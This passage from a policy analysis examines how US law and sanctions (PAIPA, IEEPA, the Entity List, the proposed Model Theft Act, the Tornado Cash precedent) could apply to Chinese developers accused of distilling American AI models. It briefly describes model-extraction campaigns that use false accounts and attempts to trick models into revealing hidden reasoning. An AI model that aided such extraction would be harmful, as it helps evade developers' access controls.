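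The State Department imposed the first PAIPA sanctions on 24 February 2026, in the Operation Zero case. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) names the three targets as the dealer Sergey Zelenyuk, his company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. At the same time, OFAC used the cyber order to sanction those three and others connected to them. According to Baker McKenzie, the network had bought at least eight zero-day exploits, which attack software through flaws its maker does not yet know about. The seller, a former employee of an American defence contractor, later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* calls the action a notable shift for a government that had mostly left trade-secret theft to lawsuits and prosecutions.

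The case shows that the administration is willing to use PAIPA, but it is a poor precedent for distillation. The contractor had kept its tools secret, and the insider who sold them had admitted the theft. The Chinese developers, to whom nobody sold Claude's weights, asked Claude questions and kept the answers, which Anthropic provides as a commercial service.

Specialists disagree on whether to use PAIPA. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends considering PAIPA designations alongside the Entity List. Just Security recommends holding off on PAIPA at first, because it would largely duplicate other sanctions and would raise the novel question of whether outputs extracted from a model are trade secrets. That seems the better advice, because the government would gain few new penalties, and a defeat in court would help every other developer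 accused of the same thing.

### Whether distillation is theft

US law protects information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has value because others do not know it. A single answer Claude gives a paying customer does not qualify, because Anthropic has disclosed it to the customer, who can usually publish it.

Taking a very large number of a model's answers might still count as taking a trade secret. Compulife, an American company, keeps a database of life insurance premiums, and anyone could get individual quotes free on a public website. A competitor obtained more than 43 million of these quotes from a hacker, who had used a program to request them automatically. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that taking enough public quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, and in 2024 it upheld a judgment against the competitor.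 Anthropic could argue that 13 million exchanges with Claude are a similar case.

But Compulife's quotes together were a copy of part of its database, while even millions of Claude's answers are not a copy of any part of its weights. Another company can use the answers to train different weights that behave similarly, so the secret would have to be the model's abilities, which Anthropic advertises and sells. Trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. It does not permit acquiring a secret by misrepresentation, so the false accounts would again be central to the argument.

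A model's hidden reasoning is a more promising candidate. Several developers show users only a summary of it, partly to stop competitors from training on the full text. Someone who tricks the model into revealing that text has taken something its owner tried to keep secret. The attempt Google reported against Gemini was of this kind, though Google did not attribute it to a Chinese developer. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. That produces a new explanation for the user, which Anthropic would find harder to call a secret.

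Copyright protects the developers even less. US copyright law covers only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. Text that Claude writes largely by itself therefore probably has no copyright owner. Anthropic's consumer terms have also assigned its rights in outputs, "if any", to users who comply with the terms. The program that runs a model may be copyrighted, but distilling the model doesn't involve copying that program. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, calls the question of who ultimately owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

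The American developers' terms of service generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. If a customer breaches those terms, the developer can close the account and sue for damages. It may struggle to enforce a judgment in China, or even to show that MiniMax agreed to the terms if a reseller opened the accounts. Breach of contract is not theft, and governments do not normally freeze a company's assets for it.

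Lying to get the contract is more serious. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor had won public work by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Supreme Court held that someone who wins a contract with such a lie can be guilty of fraud even without meaning to cause the victim financial loss. On that reasoning, buying access to Claude under a false identity could be fraud even if the buyer paid every bill.

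The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, also fits better than trade-secret law. It punishes people who obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court limited it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that a police officer who took money to look up a number plate in a database had not broken the Act. He had misused the information, but he was entitled to open the database. A customer with a genuine account who trains a model on the answers has probably not broken the Act either.

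Anthropic, however, does not sell to Chinese companies, and it closed accounts it traced to them. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company had broken the Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet address. Developers that replaced banned accounts with new ones did something similar. Just Security also says the Act may fit more directly than trade-secret law, but that any indictment of people in China would probably be hard to enforce.

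The legal complaint against the Chinese developers is therefore much stronger on how they got access to the models than on what they did with the answers. This supports the narrower wording of Bessent's post over the wording he used in his interview. A Chinese company that obtained access openly and trained on the outputs against the seller's terms would have breached a contract, but perhaps done nothing else unlawful.

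### The objection that American developers did the same

American developers trained their own models on text from the internet, often without asking its writers and sometimes in breach of websites' terms. After Anthropic's disclosures in February, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", as Just Security recounts. Musk owns a competitor, but others have made the same complaint. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for collecting its users' posts in breach of its terms.

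Just Security replies that the Chinese developers deliberately evaded restrictions with tens of thousands of false accounts, and that American courts can hold American developers responsible for infringing copyright. It also argues that the government is acting to keep advanced AI out of the Chinese military, whatever the American companies may have done.

The reply about the courts has some merit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training a model on books was lawful fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. He considered the training separately from how the company had acquired the text, and the administration likewise uses the method of acquisition to distinguish legitimate distillation from theft. But the same ruling would also help a Chinese developer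 that trained on Claude's answers it found on public web pages.

The reply about evasion depends on the facts, since Reddit alleges that Anthropic kept collecting posts after saying it had stopped. Anyone who gives the reply about national security largely concedes the objection, because that reply justifies sanctions on grounds unrelated to theft. The objection would make little difference in court, because OFAC has to show what the target did and what threat it posed, not that the victim behaved well. The objection is more likely to matter abroad, where American diplomats have been asking other governments to treat distillation as a wrong.

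### An order written for distillation

IEEPA requires a foreign threat, but not a theft or any other crime. The president could therefore declare an emergency over the extraction of American AI capabilities and authorise sanctions on anyone who uses false accounts to collect a model's outputs on a large scale. OFAC would still need evidence that a particular company had done this, but it would not have to show that the company stole trade secrets.

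Just Security recommends such an order, partly because it could provide for penalties short of blocking, which is the only penalty the cyber order offers. A new order could, for example, bar American cloud companies from renting computing power for AI training to certain Chinese developers, without affecting those developers' property or other business. Just Security would start with the Entity List, then sanction the executives, researchers and engineers involved, along with the resellers, and fully block the laboratories only if nothing changed. At each step the government would state what a developer must do to have the penalties lifted, such as ending its campaigns and closing its networks of accounts.

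The difficulty is drafting the order. An order limited to false accounts would miss a company that used a subsidiary's genuine account. An order against all unauthorised distillation would let American companies decide, through their terms of service, which foreigners the government could sanction. Neither problem would stop a president who wanted to act. In October 2026, AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* was still urging the administration to use the tools it had, so the delay seems to come more from policy than from a lack of power.

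### The list of Chinese military-industrial companies

OFAC also keeps a list of Chinese military-industrial companies under an IEEPA order of November 2020, which President Biden rewrote in June 2021. A company qualifies if it operates, or has operated, in China's defence or surveillance-technology sector, so distillation is irrelevant to the test. Listing a company forbids Americans to buy or sell its publicly traded shares and bonds, but does not freeze its property or forbid Americans to buy its products.

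OFAC has already listed an AI company on this basis. In December 2021 it added SenseTime, which makes facial recognition software, as the company was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and completed it later that month. A listing would affect the accused developers unequally. MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and Alibaba's trade in New York, but DeepSeek belongs to a private hedge fund and has no public shares that Americans could be barred from buying.

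To meet the test, the government would have to connect a developer to military or surveillance work. Just Security cites research by the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, that documented dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. These contracts are limited evidence of a connection, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a military contractor can use them without the company's knowledge. American officials also allege that DeepSeek has "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The case would be much stronger if they could document that support.

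They would need to, because a similar designation has failed in court. In January 2021 the Defense Department named the phone maker Xiaomi a Chinese military company, under a different law that led to the same kind of investment ban. Its evidence included Xiaomi's plans to invest in AI and fast mobile networks, and an award that the Chinese government had given the company's founder. A federal judge found this evidence inadequate, even with deference to the government, and suspended the designation in March 2021. The department dropped it two months later.

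### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Bills in Congress would write distillation into sanctions law. The most advanced is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0, according to IAPS. In June, Huizenga tried to attach a later version to the annual defence bill by filing the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

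The Act calls the conduct it would punish a "model extraction attack", not "theft". It defines this as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another model, if the person doing it gets round access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid training on the outputs. Any one of these is enough, so the Act would cover a foreign company that used genuine credentials but broke those terms. Unlike Bessent's post, the Act does not require the extraction to be covert or on an industrial scale.

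It also reaches beyond China, because an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who attempts such an attack. A French university laboratory that trained a small model on Claude's answers in breach of the terms of service could in theory qualify. This breadth may explain some of the unease among the bill's supporters. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, calls the bill a strong starting point but wants changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research. The Act does not cover American distillers or the distillation of open-weight models, so a Chinese developer could still distill another Chinese developer's open-weight model.

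The Act would also make proof easier because officials would not need to see inside a developer's training runs. They could infer the developer's purpose from the volume and pattern of its requests, their focus on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts and the timing of its next model. Anthropic used much the same signs to identify the February campaigns.

Within 180 days of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to determine which foreigners had carried out such attacks and which had supplied the false accounts. It would also study their methods, any help from foreign governments and the damage done. Thirty days later it would report to Congress, in unclassified form with a classified annex if necessary, and it would update the report annually for three years. Just Security argues that this process would be important because it could establish how much each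 laboratory depends on distillation, in a debate that has so far relied on the targeted companies' own disclosures.

Commerce would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those who had conducted or directed attacks "in the past year". That limit could exclude the best-documented cases. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026 and Commerce took the full 180 days, it would finish the list at the end of June 2027. The list would then cover only attacks since the end of June 2026. It would miss the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 and the one it attributed to Alibaba, which ended on 5 June.

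**Entity List vote.** Within 210 days, the committee that controls the Entity List would have to vote on whether to add the attackers, the suppliers of accounts, and companies at least half owned by either. It could decide against listing them. The June text seems to require a vote only for attacks that happen after Commerce has finished its first assessment. The committee could list DeepSeek or Moonshot for earlier conduct under its existing powers, but the Act would not require it to vote on doing so.

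**Optional blocking.** The president "may" use IEEPA to block the property of any entity of concern that Commerce identifies, and this provision does cover past attacks. It has the usual exceptions for humanitarian aid, intelligence work and US obligations to the United Nations. It adds little to the president's powers, since he can already block property by declaring an emergency and issuing an order, and the June text does not waive the emergency declaration. Just Security defends "may" over "must", arguing that a president can bargain with a penalty he is free to withhold.

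A cost estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), suggests that the Act would have little practical effect. CBO expects it to affect "very few additional people and entities" and to cost $35 million up to 2031, for sharing information about threats and preparing reports. But FDD Action (2026), a campaign group, argues that the Act would close a loophole that lets China avoid American controls on AI chips by distilling American models instead of training its own.

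Huizenga tried to add the Act to the 2027 defence bill but did not succeed in the House. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists more than 300 amendments for the floor, and his only entry concerns sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain.

The two chambers could still add the Act to the final defence bill during negotiations. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version of the bill that the full House had passed by October with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported on 12 November that senators were still trying to change the text.

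The Senate also has a bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act), which went to the Banking Committee on 5 August. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Sen. Bill Hagerty's office, lists two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. One of the Republicans, Tim Scott, chairs the committee, so the bill should at least get a hearing.

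## What would blocking sanctions on a Chinese developer forbid?

Blocking sanctions would end almost all business between a Chinese developer and anyone in the United States. American customers could not pay it, American companies could not supply it, and American banks would have to freeze its money. Companies elsewhere could still do business with it if those dealings involved no dollars or American suppliers, but they would risk being sanctioned themselves.

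The United States has already blocked one Chinese AI start-up over American technology, though not for distillation. On 19 October it sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, along with the investor MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected to it. The start-up's founder, Linwei Ding, is a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing Google's trade secrets on AI computing. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), Ding had claimed that his company could replicate Google's AI infrastructure.

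The government acted under PAIPA, the 2023 law on trade-secret theft. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the five penalties imposed on the partnerships. The government froze their property, capped loans from American banks at $10 million a year, barred foreign-exchange dealings and bank transfers under US jurisdiction, and banned Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. The freeze makes the other four penalties largely redundant. It has an exception for importing goods, which a freeze under the 2015 cyber sanctions order would not automatically have.

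### The first days after a listing

If OFAC added Moonshot AI to the SDN List under the cyber order, an American bank that held an account for Moonshot would have to freeze it at once. The money would still belong to Moonshot and would earn interest, but nobody could move it without OFAC's permission. American people and companies would also have to freeze anything else of value they held for Moonshot or owed it, such as unused cloud credit or royalties.

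Payments would stop next, because dollar transfers between two foreign companies usually pass through a bank in New York. If a Malaysian customer then sent Moonshot $50,000, that bank would have to put the money in a blocked account. Moonshot would not receive it, and the customer would not get it back. Banks reject and return a payment when sanctions prohibit the transfer but no blocked person has an interest in the money. Rejections are more common under embargoes on whole countries.

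American customers would also have to cancel their subscriptions to Moonshot's services, and American suppliers would have to stop supplying Moonshot. In its release on First VPN, the service that hid ransomware gangs' traffic, the U.S. Treasury describes the ban as covering funds, goods and services provided to a sanctioned party or received from one. It makes no exception for free services, so an American company could not give Moonshot a free account either. An app store run from California would have to remove Moonshot's app.

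Just Security expects blocking sanctions to disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and to raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. If Moonshot were sanctioned, Anysphere, which based a product on one of Moonshot's models, could no longer pay Moonshot for anything. It is less clear whether Anysphere could keep running weights it had already downloaded, since IEEPA exempts some dealings in information.

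Anyone who froze Moonshot's property or rejected a payment would have ten business days to report it to OFAC. Each year, anyone still holding frozen property on 30 June would have to report it again by the end of September.

### Who has to obey

The ban applies to "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. An American engineer at Moonshot's Beijing office would therefore have to stop working there, and a Chinese student at Stanford could not do paid work for Moonshot while in the United States.

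An American company's British subsidiary is not a US person under the cyber rules if it is a separate British company. It could buy from Moonshot in pounds, but no American manager could approve the purchase and no American bank could handle the payment. Many multinationals would probably find it easier to apply the ban everywhere.

Foreign companies can also break US law by causing an American to violate sanctions. CSE Global, a Singaporean engineering group, paid about $12 million in 2017 to settle such a case. A subsidiary had used a dollar account in Singapore to pay suppliers for work on Iranian energy projects, and the transfers went through American banks, which unknowingly provided services to Iran. If Moonshot were blocked, a Singaporean hosting company that let it train on servers rented from Amazon would run the same risk, because it would cause Amazon to serve a blocked company.

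### The 50 percent rule

Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own half of it or more, directly or indirectly, even if OFAC has not listed the company itself. For example, if one blocked firm owns 30 percent of a cloud company and another owns 25 percent, the cloud company is blocked because their combined share is 55 percent. If one blocked firm owned 49 percent and no other blocked person held a share, the company would not be blocked under this rule.

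OFAC assesses indirect ownership one step at a time. If Moonshot owned 60 per cent of a holding company that owned 50 per cent of a data centre, the data centre would be blocked. OFAC would treat the holding company as blocked and then count its full 50 per cent stake in the data centre, even though Moonshot's proportional share would be only 30 per cent.

According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), one of the MiraclePlus partnerships listed in October belonged wholly to another. Freezing the owner alone would have frozen both, but naming the second meant banks didn't have to discover the connection themselves. Freezing MiraclePlus would not automatically freeze most of the start-ups it funds, because an early investor usually takes a small share.

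The rule runs down from owner to subsidiary and never up, which makes the choice of target important.

| If OFAC listed | The rule would also block | The rule would not block |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Its majority-owned subsidiaries | Alibaba and its other shareholders |
| DeepSeek | Its majority-owned subsidiaries | The hedge fund High-Flyer; DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng |
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek, if he still owns at least half | Companies he manages but owns less than half of |
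| Alibaba Group | Its cloud business and majority-owned shopping sites | Ant Group (33 per cent); Moonshot (about 36 per cent in 2024) |

Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it owned 36 per cent of Moonshot, though later funding rounds have probably changed that share. If Alibaba still held 36 per cent, sanctions on Alibaba alone would not block Moonshot. If OFAC also blocked another shareholder with 14 per cent, their combined stake would reach the 50 per cent threshold and Moonshot would be blocked as well.

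Qwen, the laboratory behind Alibaba's models, is part of the group and has no shareholders of its own, so OFAC would have to list either the group or the subsidiary that employs the researchers. Listing the group would affect a great many people with no connection to AI. An American shopkeeper who ordered phone cases through Alibaba.com would be dealing with a blocked company, and a pension fund that held Alibaba's New York shares could not sell them without a licence. Moonshot has no public shares or shopping sites, so the Americans affected by listing it would mostly be software companies and their suppliers.

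Even a listing of the whole Alibaba group might not block every business Alibaba controls. It controls some of its Chinese internet businesses through contracts instead of shares, and the 50 percent rule counts only ownership. OFAC would have to name those businesses to be sure of blocking them.

### Penalties

Civil liability for breaking sanctions is strict, so OFAC can fine a company that did not know it was dealing with a blocked person. The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA, which is adjusted for inflation, was $377,700 per violation in January 2025, or twice the value of the transaction if that was greater. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations and can reach a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

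If an American software company paid Moonshot $20,000 a month and failed to notice the listing for six months, it would have committed at least six violations. The maximum fine at the 2025 rate would be about $2.3 million, although the payments totaled only $120,000. OFAC rarely asks for the maximum after an honest mistake. If the company reported itself and OFAC did not consider the case egregious, the starting point for the fine under OFAC's published guidelines would be half the value of the payments, or $60,000.

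Apple made a mistake of this kind with apps from SIS, a Slovenian software company that OFAC had listed under a narcotics programme, and paid $466,912 in 2019 to settle the case. Its screening software had failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on OFAC's list. Chinese developers would be harder to screen for. Moonshot's Chinese name is Yuezhi Anmian, and a supplier's records might contain either name, or only a subsidiary's.

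### When a foreign bank or cloud company would face sanctions

Secondary sanctions punish foreigners for dealings that involve no American. They usually threaten a foreign bank with the loss of its correspondent accounts, the accounts at American banks through which it makes dollar payments. Few international banks would risk losing these for one customer. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Global Network Procuring Weapons for Iranian Regime* announces sanctions on people and companies, some based in Nigeria, Italy and Russia, accused of seeking arms for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It warns that a foreign bank that knowingly handles a "significant transaction" for any of them could lose its correspondent accounts or face strict conditions on them.

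The First VPN release has no such warning, because the cyber order does not provide for that penalty. A Chinese bank that handled Moonshot's payroll in yuan would not face that penalty if OFAC listed Moonshot under the cyber order alone. The president could add the penalty in a new order on distillation.

But OFAC could still sanction the bank, since the cyber order also covers anyone who gives material support to a person already blocked under it. Being sanctioned for such support would be the main risk for foreign cloud companies, which have no correspondent accounts to lose. The White House has accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. If OFAC listed Moonshot, a Thai data centre that kept renting chips to it could be listed too. OFAC would have to choose to act against the data centre, and might hesitate in a friendly country. Even so, a data centre that buys its chips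 from Nvidia and borrows in dollars would have a strong reason to drop one Chinese customer rather than risk being listed.

Investors also face a risk under PAIPA. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that the State Department listed MiraclePlus for giving Ding's start-up seed capital in return for a share, which the department considered significant support connected to the theft. The department did not find that MiraclePlus had taken anything from Google. A fund that backed a developer accused of distillation might face the same risk, although the government would first have to establish that distillation was trade-secret theft.

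### Licences and wind-down periods

OFAC can license dealings that its sanctions would otherwise forbid. A specific licence covers one applicant, while a general licence is published and can be used by anyone who meets its terms, without applying. When OFAC lists a company with many customers, it often issues a general licence that gives those customers a short wind-down period to end their dealings lawfully.

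The time allowed to wind down dealings varies. OFAC's *General License EE* (2026) gave customers of an Indian shipping company, Samudra Marine Services, 15 days. OFAC's *General License No. 36* (2026) allowed 30 days for Autistici Inventati, an Italian collective that provides email and web hosting, and is perhaps the better precedent for a developer with customers online. It also covered any company at least half owned by the collective, and required that any payment to the collective go into a blocked account. On those terms, an American business could take up to 30 days to move its work from Kimi to another model and pay its last bill into an account that Moonshot could not draw on.

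EconoTimes reports that in the Google case, OFAC issued a licence giving people three months, until 19 January 2027, to wind down dealings with MiraclePlus and its partnerships. The licence did not cover Ding's start-up. OFAC could likewise give a Chinese developer's investors time to withdraw while cutting off the accused company immediately.

A licence must also cover the people who run the company. OFAC's *General License GG* (2026) lets customers of a firm called Karnakis and Karnakis deal with its blocked officers and employees where necessary to end their business with it. If OFAC listed both Moonshot and its chief executive, customers would need similar permission before he could sign a termination agreement with them.

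One short licence would hardly be enough for Alibaba. When OFAC blocked the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025, it issued several licences at once, including one that gave investors about a month to sell the companies' shares and debt. JD Supra's *OFAC Increases Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil* warned clients that after the wind-down they would need a specific licence even to collect money they were owed. A year later OFAC was still revising the exceptions, and its *Iran-related Designations; Cuba Designation* (2026) includes the latest version of a licence for Lukoil's service stations outside Russia. Alibaba has shops, warehouses and cloud customers in many countries, and would probably need at least as many exceptions.

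### Starting with individuals and resellers

OFAC could first sanction the people who arrange access to American models, without yet sanctioning the developer. It has often taken this approach to other kinds of online deception. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* announced sanctions on ten individuals and one organisation over schemes in which North Korean technology workers defrauded American companies.

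In the First VPN case, OFAC listed the administrator as well as the company and published two of his false names, which makes it harder for him to start again under another brand. OFAC could list a reseller of Claude accounts in the same way, and American payment companies and AI developers would then have to refuse him. But resellers already use false names because Anthropic refuses them, so a listing would add little unless it exposed those names. European police, with help from the FBI, had also shut down First VPN's website at least two months before OFAC sanctioned it. Chinese police are unlikely to shut down a reseller in Shenzhen.

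If Treasury sanctioned a developer's executives and researchers but not the company itself, American banks would freeze their accounts, and American universities and companies could not employ them. Americans could usually still do business with the company, because managing a company does not count as owning it, but they could not accept a contract signed by a sanctioned executive.

DeepSeek may be an exception. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held about 84 per cent of the company, according to Chinese company records reported in the press in 2025. Unless new investors have since reduced his share to below half, listing Liang as a milder first step would also block DeepSeek on the same day. To avoid that, OFAC would have to list other staff instead or issue a general licence for dealings with the company.

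### Getting off the list

A blocked company can petition OFAC for removal by showing that the listing was a mistake or that circumstances have changed. The Treasury says sanctions aim to change behaviour, not to punish. A developer might offer to close its networks of accounts and stop collecting outputs from American models, but OFAC would struggle to check that promise without access to the developer's training records.

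Changes in ownership are easier to verify. When OFAC listed Oleg Deripaska in April 2018, it also listed companies he controlled, including Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminium producers. Aluminium prices rose sharply, and OFAC repeatedly extended the deadline for winding down business with Rusal. In January 2019 it removed Rusal and its parent, En+, from the list, but not Deripaska himself, after he agreed to cut his stake in En+ from about 70 per cent to below 45 per cent and give up control.

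## Can a model itself be sanctioned, or only its maker?

OFAC could sanction Moonshot AI, but it would have trouble sanctioning Kimi K3, the model whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026. OFAC's powers cover people and their property. Once an American has downloaded the weights, Moonshot may no longer have a property interest in that copy, and IEEPA bars the president from restricting imports of information. No court has decided how either limit applies to model weights. However, Moonshot requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a contract with it before they use K3 commercially, which makes OFAC's task easier.

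### Whether the developer keeps an interest in a downloaded copy

The SDN List includes ships, aircraft and cryptocurrency addresses as well as people. OFAC lists them because a sanctioned person has an interest in them. IEEPA likewise lets the president block property only if a foreign country or national has "any interest" in it. OFAC could add "Kimi K3" to Moonshot's entry, but this would affect an American's copy only if Moonshot still had an interest in that copy.

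OFAC defines an interest broadly, as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", but it accepts that a maker's interest can end. After it sanctioned the Russian arms manufacturer Kalashnikov Concern in July 2014, OFAC told American gun owners that a rifle was not blocked if its owner had fully paid for it before the listing and Kalashnikov had no remaining interest in it. A dealer who held rifles on consignment could not rely on that answer, because Kalashnikov had not yet been paid for them.

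An American who downloads weights for free and owes the developer nothing is in much the same position as the rifle owner, while a hosting company that owes Moonshot a share of its sales is closer to the dealer.

The comparison is imperfect because a developer may also hold a copyright in the weights, and OFAC's definition of property includes copyrights. The Treasury could therefore argue that Moonshot has an interest in every copy of K3. But it is unclear whether American copyright law protects weights. It requires a human author, which leaves Anthropic with little claim to Claude's answers. The same rule could leave Moonshot with little claim to K3's weights, because a training program set their 2.8 trillion numbers. Moonshot's engineers chose the model's design and training data, which may or may not be enough to make them the weights' authors.

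### The Tornado Cash listing

The Treasury has tried once before to sanction software that anyone could use, and it lost in court. The software, Tornado Cash, hid the origin of cryptocurrency. Payments on the Ethereum network are public, so anyone can follow money from one address to the next. A Tornado Cash user kept a secret code and paid a fixed amount into a pool with many other people's deposits. Later the user could withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving they had a valid code, without revealing it. An observer could not tell which deposit the money came from.

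Smart contracts ran the pools. These are programs stored on a blockchain, the network's shared record, that run automatically when somebody sends them a request. The developers could change the contracts at first, but in 2020 they gave up that ability in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than a thousand participants. According to Midpage's summary, *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), nobody, including the developers, owned the contracts or could alter them after that.

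OFAC put Tornado Cash on the SDN List on 8 August 2022, under the same cyber order it could now use against Moonshot. It said users had laundered more than $7 billion through the pools since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. According to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024), the listing named cryptocurrency addresses and the project's website, and barred Americans from all dealings with Tornado Cash. Some of the addresses belonged to the smart contracts themselves. OFAC reissued the listing in November under a second order, on North Korea. This time it described Tornado Cash as an organisation made up of its founders, developers and the holders of its digital token, who voted on how to run it.

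The first listing of Tornado Cash left programmers unsure whether they could keep its code. GitHub, the American site that hosted the code, removed it and suspended the developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, posted a copy for teaching. In September 2022 OFAC said Americans could copy the code, put it online, discuss it, teach it and print it in textbooks, as long as they did not make a prohibited transaction with Tornado Cash. GitHub then restored the code.

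On that reasoning, Americans could still copy, study and republish K3's weights if OFAC listed Moonshot. The guidance is less clear about running them, because OFAC distinguished between handling a program and using it. But running K3 differs from using Tornado Cash, whose users sent money into pools that OFAC regarded as the organisation's property, because someone who runs K3 on their own computers sends nothing to Moonshot and receives nothing from it.

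### Van Loon v. Treasury

Six Tornado Cash users sued with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) sets out their three arguments: that Tornado Cash was not a foreign national or person, that the unchangeable contracts were not property, and that Tornado Cash could have no interest in them. They objected to the listing of software, not of "the rogue persons and entities who abuse it", as the court put it in a passage quoted by White.

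A federal judge in Texas ruled for the Treasury in August 2023. He compared the contracts to vending machines, which make a standing offer to anyone who pays, and he accepted that the organisation had an interest in them because they could earn fees for its members.

On 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision, ruling that the contracts were not property. The judges gave "property" the ordinary meaning it had when Congress passed IEEPA in 1977. In passages quoted by Inverse Condemnation, a blog on property law, the court reasoned that property must be "capable of being owned" and that ownership requires at least "some dominion". An owner can normally keep other people from using their property, but nobody could stop anyone from using these contracts, including North Korean hackers, who could go on using them while the sanctions were in force.

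The Treasury pointed out that its definition of property includes contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The court answered that people can own rights in contracts and services too, so the definition still required an owner, as Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, explains. It also held that the code was neither a contract nor a service, according to BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024). A contract needs two parties, and here there was no second party. The code was also a tool that someone might use to provide a service, not a service itself. The judges recognised that some dangerous technology would therefore escape OFAC, but left the remedy to the legislature, writing "Perhaps Congress will update IEEPA" (quoted in Dynamis LLP's *Decentralized Tech Triumph*).

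The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025 instead of taking the case to the Supreme Court. In April the Texas judge declared the listing unlawful and permanently barred OFAC from enforcing it. Roman Semenov, a founder whom OFAC had listed separately in 2023, remained on the list.

*Van Loon* binds federal judges only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so other courts could disagree. A judge in Florida had upheld the same listing in 2023, and that case ended without a decision on appeal. If Moonshot or its American users sued in Washington, the judge could find *Van Loon* persuasive but would not have to follow it.

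### Weights compared with smart contracts

Chinese developers publish weights on different terms, which affect the comparison. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell a work if they keep the copyright notice. K3's licence is more restrictive.

| | Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the copy in use | Nobody; all users shared the same contracts | Whoever downloaded it | Whoever downloaded it |
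| What the maker can still forbid | Nothing | Very little | Commercial use by many sellers of model access, unless they sign a contract |
| Whether the maker can change or recall it | No | Not once downloaded | Not once downloaded |
| Whether the maker earns from others' use | Disputed | No | Yes, if those contracts provide for it |

Moonshot can delete its own page on Hugging Face, the site where it published K3, but it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded. In that respect, the weights resemble the Tornado Cash smart contracts. But Tornado Cash users all sent requests to the same programs on a shared network, whereas each download of K3 creates a separate copy that its holder can alter, delete or keep from others. Such a copy can be owned, so a court could accept *Van Loon* in full and still hold that the copy is property.

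The American who downloaded the file would be its obvious owner, and the Treasury would have to show that Moonshot also had an interest in it. The Fifth Circuit did not need to decide what counts as an interest. The argument that DeepSeek has an interest in a downloaded copy of R1 would be weak, because DeepSeek already lets everyone do almost anything with the weights, and a copyright notice alone is a very small interest to justify freezing a file.

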